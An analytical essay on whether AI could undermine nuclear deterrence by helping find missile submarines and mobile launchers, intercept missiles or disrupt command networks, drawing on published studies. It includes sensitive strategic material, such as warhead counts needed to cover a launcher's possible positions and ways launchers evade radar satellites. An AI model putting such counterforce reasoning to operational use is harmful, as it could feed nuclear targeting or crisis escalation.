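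Each attack submarine therefore sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. If the targets stayed still, the Americans would find all five in about 63 days. But the targets move, sometimes into water that the Americans have already searched. The usual formula for a random search gives the chance of finding one submarine after time t as

P = 1 − e^(−t/T),

where T is the time needed to sweep the whole region once. Reaching 95 per cent takes about three times T, or roughly 180 days. For all five submarines, the hunters have to succeed five times, so the chance is P⁵.

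The table shows Stefanick's results for a sonar range of 10 kilometres, along with results from the same formula for 20 kilometres, which assume that AI has doubled the range.

| Detection range | Chance of finding all five in 60 days | Chance of finding all five in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | About 10% | 77% |
| 20 km | About 45% | 98% |

Doubling the range would help the attacker, but its odds would still be worse than even after two months. That estimate favours the attacker by assuming no false alarms, no decoys and nobody hunting the attack submarines. Those submarines would also have to follow each target they found until they had found the last.

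The easiest way to avoid a long search is to start following a submarine when it leaves port. Stefanick thinks the even simpler idea of attaching a beacon to its hull is very unlikely to work, because the submarine's owner guards the port, can inspect the hull with underwater robots, and could hear any beacon loud enough for the attacker to hear.

### Quieting, decoys and a changing ocean

Navies can make submarines quieter by isolating machinery from the hull and improving the propeller. Stefanick doubts that signal processing can fully compensate for this, and notes that passive sonar's detection range appears to be shrinking despite better processing. But once a submarine is quieter than the sea around it, further quieting doesn't help much. Stefanick expects maintenance to matter more than new designs over the next twenty years.

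Decoys are meant to cause errors at the classification stage. The simplest is an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine. In shallow water, sound loses much of its high-frequency detail over distance, which makes the recording harder to tell from a real submarine. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a more elaborate decoy, a large drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres. Stefanick cautions that outsiders can't tell whether it works as advertised.

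Generative AI could produce more convincing false signals. In 2019, two RAND researchers suggested that military deception might be AI's "killer app". Stefanick expects a smaller gain here, since a plain recording already works fairly well. The defender can also jam the hunter's sensors with noise or false echoes, or cut the communication links between them. A network that combines raw data from many sensors detects weaker signals than one in which each sensor reports only its own detections, but it depends more on those links because it has to send much more data.

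Conditions in the water can matter more than any of this. In the deep central South China Sea, background noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Off Hainan, an island where China bases missile submarines, small changes in direction can change how much sound is lost by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000 in intensity. In the Barents Sea, where Russia keeps many of its submarines, growing ship traffic has recently raised background noise by about 10 decibels, or tenfold, each decade.

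*Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) concludes that warming seas will affect how well submarines can hide. Sound travels faster in warm water and bends towards colder layers, where it travels more slowly, so temperature changes at different depths alter where sonar can detect submarines. Warming would also be a problem for AI trained on old recordings, because the same submarine may sound different in a warmer sea.

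### Why the studies disagree

Stefanick argues that AI and better sensors will protect missile submarines more than they threaten them. A navy defending its own waters can keep sensors in the same places for years, learn the local background noise, and train its AI on the known movements of its own vessels. It can use loud active sonar because it doesn't have to hide. A distant attacker has to work quietly with less data. Stefanick therefore expects submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for the next twenty years and beyond. Sanchez also thinks a serious threat is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

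Bruce Jones and David Victor reach a similar conclusion in *AI below the waterline* (Brookings, September 2026). They argue that underwater physics sharply limits "kill webs", networks that use AI to pass targets between many connected sensors and weapons. According to a summary in the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), they expect stealth rather than connectivity to decide who has the advantage underwater.

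*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), from the Australian National University, is the best-known study on the other side. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s. This figure comes from uncertain expert judgements, which a program called Intelfuze combined.

The researchers held a workshop in 2019 to choose the developments that mattered, such as batteries, underwater communication and new sensors. The group gave each one a starting chance of 50 per cent of advancing far enough, on the grounds that it had no prior information. It then judged how strongly success in one area would promote success in another, always choosing either 75 or 90 per cent. Finally, the researchers read a sample of papers and recorded each one as an opinion, usually that success was 90 per cent likely. The program combined these inputs into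 the headline figure.

Bradbury and colleagues also ran three variations. The probability fell to 71 per cent without favourable geography, rose to 88 per cent if submarines made no progress in avoiding detection, and was 83 per cent with both changes. The result was stable, but largely because most of the inputs were optimistic about detection. Better ways of hiding submarines were the only development in the model that directly reduced the probability of transparency.

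Some of the evidence was also thin. A 2015 think-tank report by Bryan Clark supplied opinions on eight of the ten developments, so the opinions are less independent than they look. A paper on detecting sharks from DNA in seawater was scored at 90 per cent as evidence that new sensors would be able to find the next generation of submarines.

The model treats each advance as making transparency more likely, whereas Stefanick describes a series of steps that all have to work. If an attacker needed three independent advances and each had a 75 per cent chance, the chance of getting all three would be only 42 per cent. Bradbury and colleagues also define transparency as the ability to detect large objects in the water. That is a much lower standard than tracking an entire fleet well enough to destroy it, so their conclusion about transparency is compatible with Stefanick's about deterrence.

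A Chinese study in 2025 made a more dramatic claim, giving a submarine a 5 per cent chance of escaping an AI-directed hunt. *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, Chen's report on the study for the *South China Morning Post*, describes a system designed by engineers led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. The system combines data from sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar with measurements of temperature and salinity, then recommends what to do next.

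That number came from computer simulations, according to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025). The simulated submarines zigzagged and released decoys, but a simulation includes only the tactics and the ocean its designers put into it. Paul Schmitt, a naval warfare specialist at the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could make hunts more successful but that a fully networked system looked optimistic, given how complex the underwater environment is. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, objected that such a result would need many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. Asia Times reports that they saw no proof that China had built and tested all this. Finding a submarine in an ocean is also a different task from catching one once helicopters are dropping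 buoys around it.

The best reason to doubt the reassuring forecasts is that AI may speed up research itself. OpenAI poses a thought experiment in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, that would produce a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of the twelve planned American *Columbia*-class missile submarines had first deployed. Research on decoys and quieting would presumably speed up too, and magnetic fields would still weaken with distance. But a navy can update its sensors' software much faster than it can replace a submarine's hull, so a sudden advance in detection could leave submarines exposed for some time. Sanchez and Stefanick's conclusions are therefore more likely to hold in the 2030s than in the 2050s.

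### Why the answer differs by country

American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, and they are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world. That area is at least ten times larger than the one in Stefanick's example, so the same ten hunters would need about five years to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a given submarine, even if they could detect it at the same range. The United States escorts its missile submarines out of port but doesn't need other warships to guard them on patrol.

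Russia and China rely more on protected waters near home, called bastions. Russia's bastions probably include the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's probably include the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. These areas are much smaller, and submarines trying to leave them may have to pass American or allied sensors. But inside a bastion, the defender can use aircraft, mines and seabed sensors against forces hunting its submarines.

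A hunter in a bastion therefore has to find its target before the defenders find the hunter. Suppose the defenders' sensors detect the hunter at rate a, and the hunter detects its target at rate b. The chance that the defenders find the hunter first is a/(a + b). If they have enough sensors to make a three times b, they will do so three times out of four. A missile submarine can also lead a possible follower past sensors that its own side has installed, which Cold War analysts called delousing.

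During the Cold War, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines without AI. American attack submarines were much quieter than the Soviet missile submarines and could follow them from port. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". In 1986 the Navy announced that it would attack Soviet missile submarines in their bastions during a war. Sinking them would not have disarmed the Soviet Union, because it kept most of its long-range warheads on land.

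Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage. Newer Russian submarines are nearly as quiet as American ones, according to a senior American general. DW describes Chinese submarines near Hainan as easy for enemy sensors to locate, but a retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the Navy could not count on finding them once a crisis had begun. He wanted American submarines to follow every Chinese missile submarine from the start of its patrol. The US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985, and only about half were in the Pacific. In a war over Taiwan, the ten in Stefanick's example would be badly needed elsewhere.

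China is building the sort of sensor network that Stefanick expects to help defenders. Its "Transparent Ocean" programme has five layers, which according to Asia Times include satellites, unmanned boats, underwater gliders, seabed sensors and a data centre. In 2017 Chinese state media announced plans to spend about 2 billion renminbi, or $300 million, on underwater surveillance in the South and East China Seas. Horowitz (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, warned that China could take the lead in fielding new undersea technology, and that its drones would be a particular problem for the US Navy in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait. A problem in narrow waters falls far short of a threat to American missile submarines in the open Pacific. Another Asia Times article interprets the network partly as a way to protect China's own missile submarines from American trackers.

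Longer-range missiles make it easier for China to keep its submarines behind such defences. Erickson (2026) reports that China has put its JL-3 missile on its existing submarines. According to research by David Logan cited by Asia Times, the JL-3 could reach the US mainland from the South China Sea, so the submarines would not have to pass Japan or the Philippines first.

China's small fleet is still exposed in peacetime. If only one of its six missile submarines is on patrol, an American attack submarine that follows it out of port could threaten every Chinese nuclear weapon at sea. Asia Times warns that this could push Beijing towards firing the missiles before it loses them. In a conventional war, the United States might create the same pressure unintentionally, because its forces would be hunting Chinese attack submarines in the same waters. Logan suggests that Washington may have to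 accept some military disadvantage to avoid threatening the missile submarines. If a missile submarine stopped answering messages, Chinese leaders might not know whether its radio had failed, the Americans had sunk it by mistake, or they were destroying China's nuclear forces.

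## Can AI track mobile land-based missiles?

A missile launcher on a road is easier to see than a submarine because radar and cameras work well on land, but it can be harder to pick out because large countries have hundreds of thousands of heavy trucks. An attacker has to identify the launcher and then follow it until a weapon arrives. AI can help with both tasks, but the most detailed public studies find that launcher crews can break a track more cheaply than an attacker can maintain it.

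### How launchers survive

Mobile launchers usually spend peacetime in garrison at known locations, where a surprise strike could hit them with little tracking. When a government raises its alert level, the launchers drive out and disperse. Crews can then park in woods or under camouflage nets, move at night or under cloud, and shelter in tunnels. If a tunnel has several exits, an attacker may see a launcher go in and not know where it will come out.

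*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) examined the DF-31, a Chinese intercontinental missile carried on a truck. Li estimated from photographs that the loaded launcher weighs 55.7 tonnes, just under the 56.1 tonnes that Chinese rules allow on ordinary roads. He suspected that the designers had given up some range and explosive power to keep the launcher under the limit.

Chinese press reports described an exercise in which launchers went on patrol only after a simulated nuclear attack. Crews fitted the warheads on the fifth day and simulated a launch on the eighth. Li thought that waiting until after an attack to move the launchers was far too late. He recommended moving a few missiles at a time in peacetime, without their warheads and preferably in cloudy weather, then hiding them at new sites.

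### How far a launcher can go

Suppose a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour. Ten minutes after the attacker loses sight of it, it could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 140 square kilometres. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so if the attacker fires at the moment of the last sighting, the area grows to about 1,260 square kilometres by the time the missile lands. If the attacker fires ten minutes after the last sighting, the area grows to about 2,230 square kilometres.

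A 56-tonne vehicle is largely limited to roads, so an attacker has less ground to cover. Li used China's average road density at the time, 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre. He assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher up to 2.9 kilometres away, so each warhead could cover about 5.75 kilometres of road. The table applies his method to a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour.

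| Time from last sighting to impact | Area (sq km) | Road in that area (km) | Warheads to cover the roads | Warheads to cover the whole area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 | 24 | 4 | 8 |
| 14 minutes | 270 | 46 | 8 | 16 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 | 214 | 37 | 76 |
| 40 minutes | 2,230 | 380 | 66 | 135 |

The last column applies where roads are very dense or the launcher can drive across country. A launcher confined to a single road could be anywhere along a 40-kilometre stretch after half an hour, and seven warheads would cover that stretch. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, give similar figures of several warheads to a dozen per launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can choose between roads or leave them.

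Li used the case of a 14-minute flight, the time a submarine-launched missile takes to travel 4,000 kilometres, and assumed that China would have about 20 launchers. Destroying each launcher would take 8 to 16 warheads, so the United States would need at most 320, which it could easily spare. Li concluded that movement alone would not save the launchers if the United States knew where every one was when it fired.

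That conclusion is now harder to support, because China has more launchers and the United States has fewer warheads. China now has up to about 155 launchers for intercontinental missiles, not counting silos. Covering all of them would take between 1,240 and 2,480 warheads. The United States has about 1,370 on its ballistic missiles and would also have to hit the silos. An attacker would therefore have to cut the time between the last sighting and impact.

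One way to hit a launcher that has moved is to send the attacking missile the launcher's new position during flight. Fetter and Sankaran report that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy could interfere with them or divert the warhead. Existing ballistic warheads also can't steer once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. Better tracking would therefore be of limited use without new missiles to exploit it.

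### Keeping hold of the track

Optical satellites take the clearest pictures, but they need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land only about 30 per cent of the time. As of 2024 the American company Planet had more than 150 shoebox-sized satellites photographing the whole Earth every day. At their resolution of four metres, an 18-metre launcher would be four or five pixels long and less than one pixel wide. Planet also had 21 higher-resolution satellites that could photograph a given place about six times a day, and it planned to raise that to as many as 30 times a day. Even 30 evenly spaced passes would be 48 minutes apart, and a launcher could drive 32 kilometres between them.

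Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar is best at showing stationary vehicles. To find moving ones, a satellite can use ground moving-target indication, which picks out echoes whose frequency has shifted because the vehicle is moving towards or away from the radar. This is difficult from orbit because, as the Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) explains, the ground is moving at about 15,000 miles per hour relative to the satellite. The office found that most of the designs it examined would need almost perfect signal processing to detect a vehicle moving at less than about 20 miles per hour. Better algorithms could significantly improve the detection of these slow vehicles.

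Li worked out how a launcher could avoid detection by a network of 21 radar satellites that the United States was then considering. He found that a row of three-storey buildings close to the road would block the radar whenever the satellite was less than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also could not detect anything almost directly below it. Together, these limits left less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the launcher, and almost no chance on a road lined with trees.

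The launcher can also hide from the radar by turning. While it drives at right angles to the radar's line of sight, it moves neither towards nor away from the satellite, so the frequency shift disappears. Li calculated that even without a turn, the launcher could vanish from the radar for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 metres in that time. If that happened at a busy junction, the radar would detect several vehicles afterwards, and there would be no sure way to tell which was the launcher.

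AI could help by re-identifying the launcher from its length, speed and likely route, but small errors add up. In Li's network, each satellite watches a place for about 13 minutes before another takes over, so there are about 110 handovers a day. If the software picks the right vehicle 99 per cent of the time at each handover, and the errors are independent, it has a one-in-three chance of still following the right vehicle after a day. It can recover if another sensor later sees the launcher clearly, so much of AI's value would be in finding lost launchers again.

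Other sensors could provide that look. Groups of satellites can locate a radio transmitter, so they could find a crew that radioed headquarters. Crews can use landlines or very short transmissions instead, and Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly cheap to set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one, with generative AI producing convincing traffic. Drones can follow a single vehicle for hours, but they can't openly fly over Russia or China in peacetime, and air defences would threaten them in a war. Sensors hidden beside a road could detect the vibration of a heavy vehicle, if someone could get there to plant them.

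Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, doubts that satellites or any other single technology will be enough. He expects progress to come from "high touch" reconnaissance, in which many kinds of sensors make frequent, unobtrusive contact with the target. His list includes drone video, mobile phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and human informants. AI would decide where to point the sensors and combine what they found. A hacked camera could then cover a stretch of road that trees hid from a satellite. Li's calculations don't include this kind of reconnaissance, which is the most plausible way for AI to overturn them.

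### What cheaper satellites change

The Congressional Budget Office considered networks of 5 to 21 radar satellites, costing from about $25 billion to more than $90 billion over 20 years. The largest network could produce an image of a chosen place within about seven minutes on average. But all of the networks left gaps in coverage that would make tracking individual vehicles impractical.

MacDonald, in *Hide and Seek* (2021), an MIT doctoral thesis, estimated what it would take to close those gaps. MacDonald simulated different satellite networks and counted how often they detected launchers. The model then calculated how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position grew, and simulated covering the resulting area with warheads. A network useful against either a major nuclear power or a weaker one needed at least 50 satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars.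 MacDonald also found that countries could defeat such a network with countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and concluded that these networks were unlikely to upset strategic stability.

Radar satellites have become much cheaper. Canada's RADARSAT-1, launched in 1995, weighed 2,750 kilograms and cost about $840 million in 2022 dollars. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 radar satellites that each weighed 85 kilograms, cost $5 million to $10 million, and produced far sharper images. The cost of reaching low orbit had also fallen, from about $65,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle to $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. MacDonald's total implies a price of around a billion dollars or more per satellite unless the network is very large, so the satellite price in the estimate now looks dated.

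The saving is smaller than those prices suggest. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each new satellite can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as one in the Congressional Budget Office's study. A hundred new satellites would cost $500 million to $1 billion, compared with about $1 billion for one from the study. The price of scanning a given area has therefore fallen by perhaps half, or somewhat more after inflation. Small antennas are also worse at detecting slow vehicles.

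A large number of small satellites provides more frequent views from more angles. Li thought an attacker would need these views to defeat the countermeasures he proposed, because one satellite might see down a street while buildings blocked another's view. He dismissed the idea as too expensive. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently, but they think a capable country could still hide its launchers. Cheap satellites weaken MacDonald's argument about cost much more than the argument about countermeasures.

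### Teaching AI to recognise a launcher

In 2017, the US military's Project Maven began using algorithms to analyse drone video from Iraq and Syria, and the Pentagon has since funded research on using AI to find and track North Korean nuclear missiles. Fetter and Sankaran describe an early failure of US Air Force recognition software that had been trained to spot a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence.

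That test took place in 2021, and image recognition has improved a lot since then. Fetter and Sankaran also cite a 2020 forecast that progress in deep learning would soon become unaffordable, which now looks wrong. The more lasting problem is that the other side will try to fool the software. Researchers have found that an image altered to mislead one recognition system will often mislead others, so an enemy might be able to design effective camouflage without seeing the American system. In 2020 a team defeated 13 recently proposed defences against such altered images.

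Simpler disguises may work just as well. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would fit inside a vehicle that looked identical to a common articulated lorry. If 300,000 similar lorries were on the road and the software misidentified one in a thousand, it would report 300 launchers that didn't exist. China could also save its best disguises for a war. The software would then have no examples to learn from, and a nuclear attacker would have no time to correct it after the first mistakes.

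### The Scud hunt and its successors

The 1991 Gulf War is the best-documented test of finding mobile launchers in wartime. Iraq had about 36 launchers for its Scud missiles and an unknown number of decoys. The United States and its allies controlled the air over a largely open desert. They made about 1,500 strikes on Iraq's missile forces and sent about 1,000 more patrols to look for launchers, but Iraq still fired 88 Scuds.

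Pilots and special forces reported destroying about 100 launchers, nearly three times as many as Iraq is thought to have had. The US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, citing the official survey of the air war, reports that most, and possibly all, of the supposed launchers that aircraft struck were decoys or other objects that looked like Scuds. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* (2026), by the military history blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, collects further details from the survey and later studies. In prewar tests, aircrews given a launcher's exact coordinates found it less than half the time. During the war, pilots saw a Scud being launched on 42 occasions but kept the launch site in view long enough to attack it on only eight.

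The hunt did have some effect. Iraq fired 49 missiles in the first ten days and 39 in the rest of the war, a drop the survey attributed to disruption of the crews' movements. Reducing launches this way is useful against conventional missiles but would do little to reassure a country facing nuclear ones.

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that 1991 is a poor guide to the present. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), they point to better radar satellites, drones, automated ground sensors and much faster data processing. A review of their work in ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, adds that modern sensors can collect data continuously and transmit it in real time. Lieber and Press concede that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge, but think countries can no longer assume concealment will protect their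 weapons.

The war in Ukraine supports part of their case. According to CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space*, commercial satellites photographed a 40-mile Russian convoy on its way to Kyiv in 2022, and ICEYE's radar satellites gathered data on Russian forces through cloud and darkness. But Russian forces weren't trying to hide the convoy, so it was easier to find than a concealed missile launcher would be.

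The American and Israeli bombing of Iran in 2026 was a closer match. In May, the *Washington Post* reported on a confidential CIA assessment that Iran still had about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers after weeks of attacks. As secretaryrofdefenserock points out, outsiders don't know how much of the bombing was aimed at launchers, and Iran's mountains and underground bases make it harder to search than the Iraqi desert. Still, this was a poor result for two of the world's most capable air forces, 35 years after the Scud hunt.

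In one respect, a nuclear attacker could do better than the attackers in both wars. A conventional bomb has to land very close to the launcher, whereas Li's 100-kiloton warhead could miss by more than two kilometres and still destroy it. But even a nuclear attack that destroyed 90 per cent of 155 Chinese launchers would leave about 15.

Lieber and Press expect the most powerful countries to keep survivable forces and weaker ones with small arsenals to struggle to do so. That seems right for mobile launchers, because North Korea has far less territory to hide them in than Russia or China and fewer ways to interfere with American satellites and drones.

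### The price of hiding

Li's work on radar allows a rough comparison of the two sides' costs. A launcher's many corners and curves reflect radar strongly. Putting the launcher inside a box with flat, slightly tilted sides would send most of the signal away from the satellite. Li calculated that cutting the reflection to a fifth would raise the number of satellites the Americans needed from 21 to 50, and cutting it to a fiftieth would raise the number to 200.

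The first of these changes would cost the United States $29 billion, at about $1 billion for each extra satellite. That is nearly $190 million for each of the 155 launchers, far more than China would have to pay for a metal box. A box used only on launchers would stand out in photographs, so China might also need to put similar boxes on ordinary trucks, but it would still spend much less than the United States.

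The cost comparison is less favourable to the hider if the attacker would have bought the satellites anyway. The United States and China are building large satellite networks to support conventional forces, and other governments may suspect that these networks will also be used to track nuclear launchers. Hiding also has drawbacks besides expense, because crews that move more often have more accidents, and dispersed launchers are harder to guard and to reach with orders.

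AI could also make hunting mobile missiles cheaper by speeding up the design and manufacture of satellites and weapons. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could be ready to disarm its rivals in two to five years. He thinks AI surveillance could locate most dispersed launchers and that the attacker would improve its methods faster than the defender could respond. But he acknowledges that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. The case for a successful hunt therefore depends on the attacker having a big lead in AI and the defender being slow to notice or respond.

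### How the hunt could start a war

Bracken worries most that hunting for mobile missiles could make crises more dangerous, even if it never becomes good enough to disarm anyone. He calls the full dispersal of a country's mobile missiles "an extraordinary, dangerous threshold" and says that no country has ever crossed it. A government might disperse its missiles to protect them or to show that it was willing to risk war. If its rival could locate the launchers precisely, dispersing them might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

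Kent's advice to find dispersal reassuring doesn't hold if the attacker can track launchers well. Launchers are most exposed to such an attacker as they leave their garrisons, because it knows where they start and can follow them from the gate. Fetter and Sankaran make the related point that an attacker who detects preparations to disperse may see a last chance to strike before the launchers scatter. That risk gives the defender a reason to send them out earlier in a crisis, perhaps before it would otherwise raise the alarm.

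Li's proposal to move a few missiles at a time in peacetime would reduce this danger, since some would already be hidden when a crisis began. But he warned that it depended on Chinese leaders believing they could evade American satellites. As long as they believed that, they could move missiles without warheads, which would lower the risk of an accident or theft. If the United States convinced them that it could track every launcher, they might start keeping nuclear warheads on the trucks. Li thought an exaggerated American claim could have this effect even if the satellites didn't work. Such a claim might also lead American officials to take more risks with China.

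## Missile defence, command networks and the odds of a complete disarming strike

An attacker that missed a few submarines or mobile launchers could still try to block orders to their crews or shoot down the missiles they fired. AI could help with both. But a complete disarming strike would need near-perfect results against every target, in an attack that nobody could rehearse. A partly successful strike is much more plausible, and a frightened leader might settle for one.

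### How AI could help intercept missiles

During the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, an intercontinental missile's engines are burning. The missile is a single hot, fragile target, but an interceptor has to be close by to reach it in time. In the midcourse phase, the missile has released its warheads, and often some decoys, which coast through space. With no air to slow them, a light balloon decoy travels as fast as a heavy warhead. In the last minute or so, the atmosphere slows light decoys more than warheads, which separates them, but by then each interceptor battery can protect only a small area.

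In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy suggested that AI could predict a missile's path, speed up decisions and compare readings from several sensors to pick out the real warheads. If a warhead travels with nine decoys and the defender fires two interceptors at every object it can't rule out, the defender needs 20 interceptors. If AI correctly rules out eight of the decoys, the defender needs four. But if the AI rules out the warhead by mistake, the defender won't fire at it.

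Winter-Levy expects this kind of recognition to remain difficult. As with disguised launchers, Russia and China have good reason to hide the examples the software would learn from. They could also fly misleading decoys in tests they expect American sensors to record.

The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success, according to the blogger Govind Pimpale. If it fired four at each warhead and their failures were independent, each warhead would have about a 96 per cent chance of being stopped. The interceptors would run out after 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be 63 per cent. According to *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, by the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026), a single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads.

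Cost has also favoured the side firing the missiles. Pimpale's essay for AI Frontiers gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the enemy's costs stayed the same, defence would become cheaper than attack.

That example assumes one interceptor per missile, but a space-based defence would need far more. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so most are out of reach when a missile takes off. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that 7,800 of them could engage only 10 missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. At that ratio, each extra missile in a salvo would require 780 more interceptors. Even at $100,000 each, those interceptors would cost $78 million, compared with $1 million for the missile.

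Space-based interceptors would be more useful to an attacker that had already destroyed most of the enemy's force. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which could engage about 130 missiles at once at the budget office's ratio. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society estimate of at least 1,600 interceptors for each modern solid-fuel missile, which would reduce the number to about 60. Russia has about 500 long-range missiles on land and at sea, far more than either figure, but either capacity might be enough to engage the missiles that survived an effective first strike. The interceptors would also need regular replacement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that atmospheric drag could bring them down within five years, so a constellation of 100,000 would need about 20,000 new ones a year.

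Better interception would also push rivals towards other ways of delivering bombs. The political scientist James Fearon discusses several in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They include hypersonic missiles that change course in flight, bombs smuggled into the target country, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo. Fearon thinks Russia developed Poseidon partly because of American missile defence and the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which had limited such defences.

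### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, to defend against every kind of missile attack, including by Russia and China. The plans made public since then are narrower. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that it would prioritise defence against attacks by "rogue" states and against decapitation, meaning a surprise strike on national leaders. The Pentagon plans to finish a first stage in 2028, mainly by connecting existing systems, and a second in 2035 using newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

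Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, may not include orbiting interceptors. The Cipher Brief quotes Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein, as saying that if interception from space "is not affordable and scalable, we will not produce it". Twelve contractors had passed the first ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests should begin in 2027. The first intercept attempts are scheduled for June 2029, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

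Guetlein puts the total cost at $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion, but over 20 years and for a system that would carry out Trump's full order. The Pentagon has refused to brief the office on its actual design. Congress has provided nearly $25 billion so far, and the next instalment is in dispute, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The administration wanted $17.1 billion for 2027 through a one-off budget procedure, but in November Senate appropriators proposed $9.4 billion through the normal process and demanded an independent cost estimate. Officials said the same month that the programme's command software had passed several tests, but they have released few details.

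Lamb and Grego see no prospect of a defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future. They also write that for the next 15 years, the current ground-based system is unlikely to be reliable against more than a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

A small defence could still matter for first-strike stability. Golden Dome was presented to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) as a defence against accidental, unauthorised, rogue, decapitation and coercive attacks. Some outside advocates of a limited defence add "ragged retaliation", meaning whatever an enemy manages to launch after its forces are attacked. Chinese planners are unlikely to find the official list reassuring, because a system that could stop a dozen North Korean missiles might also stop a dozen surviving Chinese ones. The Congressional Budget Office, quoted in Air & Space Forces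 Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, says the strategic effects depend on how an adversary perceives the defence and responds to it. Protection against decapitation could be stabilising, however, since a president who expects to survive an attack has less reason to fire early.

### Attacking the command network

The American nuclear command network has more than 150 separate systems, Lalwani said in the 80,000 Hours interview. AI could help an attacker find command posts that move by road or air, and guide weapons against the satellites that detect launches. It would be less useful against bunkers, some of which are about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct hit even if the attacker knew their exact location.

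Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference. AI can search software for flaws that an attacker might use to blind warning systems or delay orders. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find such flaws. He doubts that anyone could hack a launch-warning system outright, but thinks an attacker could make its operators less confident in it. Even a few hours of confusion would help the attacker, who could use the time to hunt for the remaining launchers and submarines.

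The effect of hacking a command network would probably be temporary. Fearon notes that the attacker would have to follow with a physical attack or overthrow the government before the victim repaired the network. Getting in would also be difficult. Goldstein and Salib point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the weapons themselves aren't connected to a network. Fearon suggests that states could isolate more of their command systems from outside networks and protect radio orders with random codes printed on paper.

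An attacker would also struggle to know in advance whether its malware would work. Testing it on the real network would risk discovery, and the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war. The attacker could test it on a replica, but would have to build the replica from limited knowledge of a very secret system. Staying inside the network for months to learn more would increase the chance of being caught.

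Some forces may fire without receiving an order. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may tell the captain to retaliate. The Soviet dead hand system, also called Perimeter, was meant to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. An attacker that cuts communications with forces like these might therefore cause a launch.

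A government that fears losing contact with its forces could automate launches or let more officers order them. Goldstein and Salib warn that either step would raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

### The odds of destroying every launcher

Suppose a country has hidden 60 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 60 is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent. On average, three launchers survive.

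| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.8% | 0.1 | 89% |

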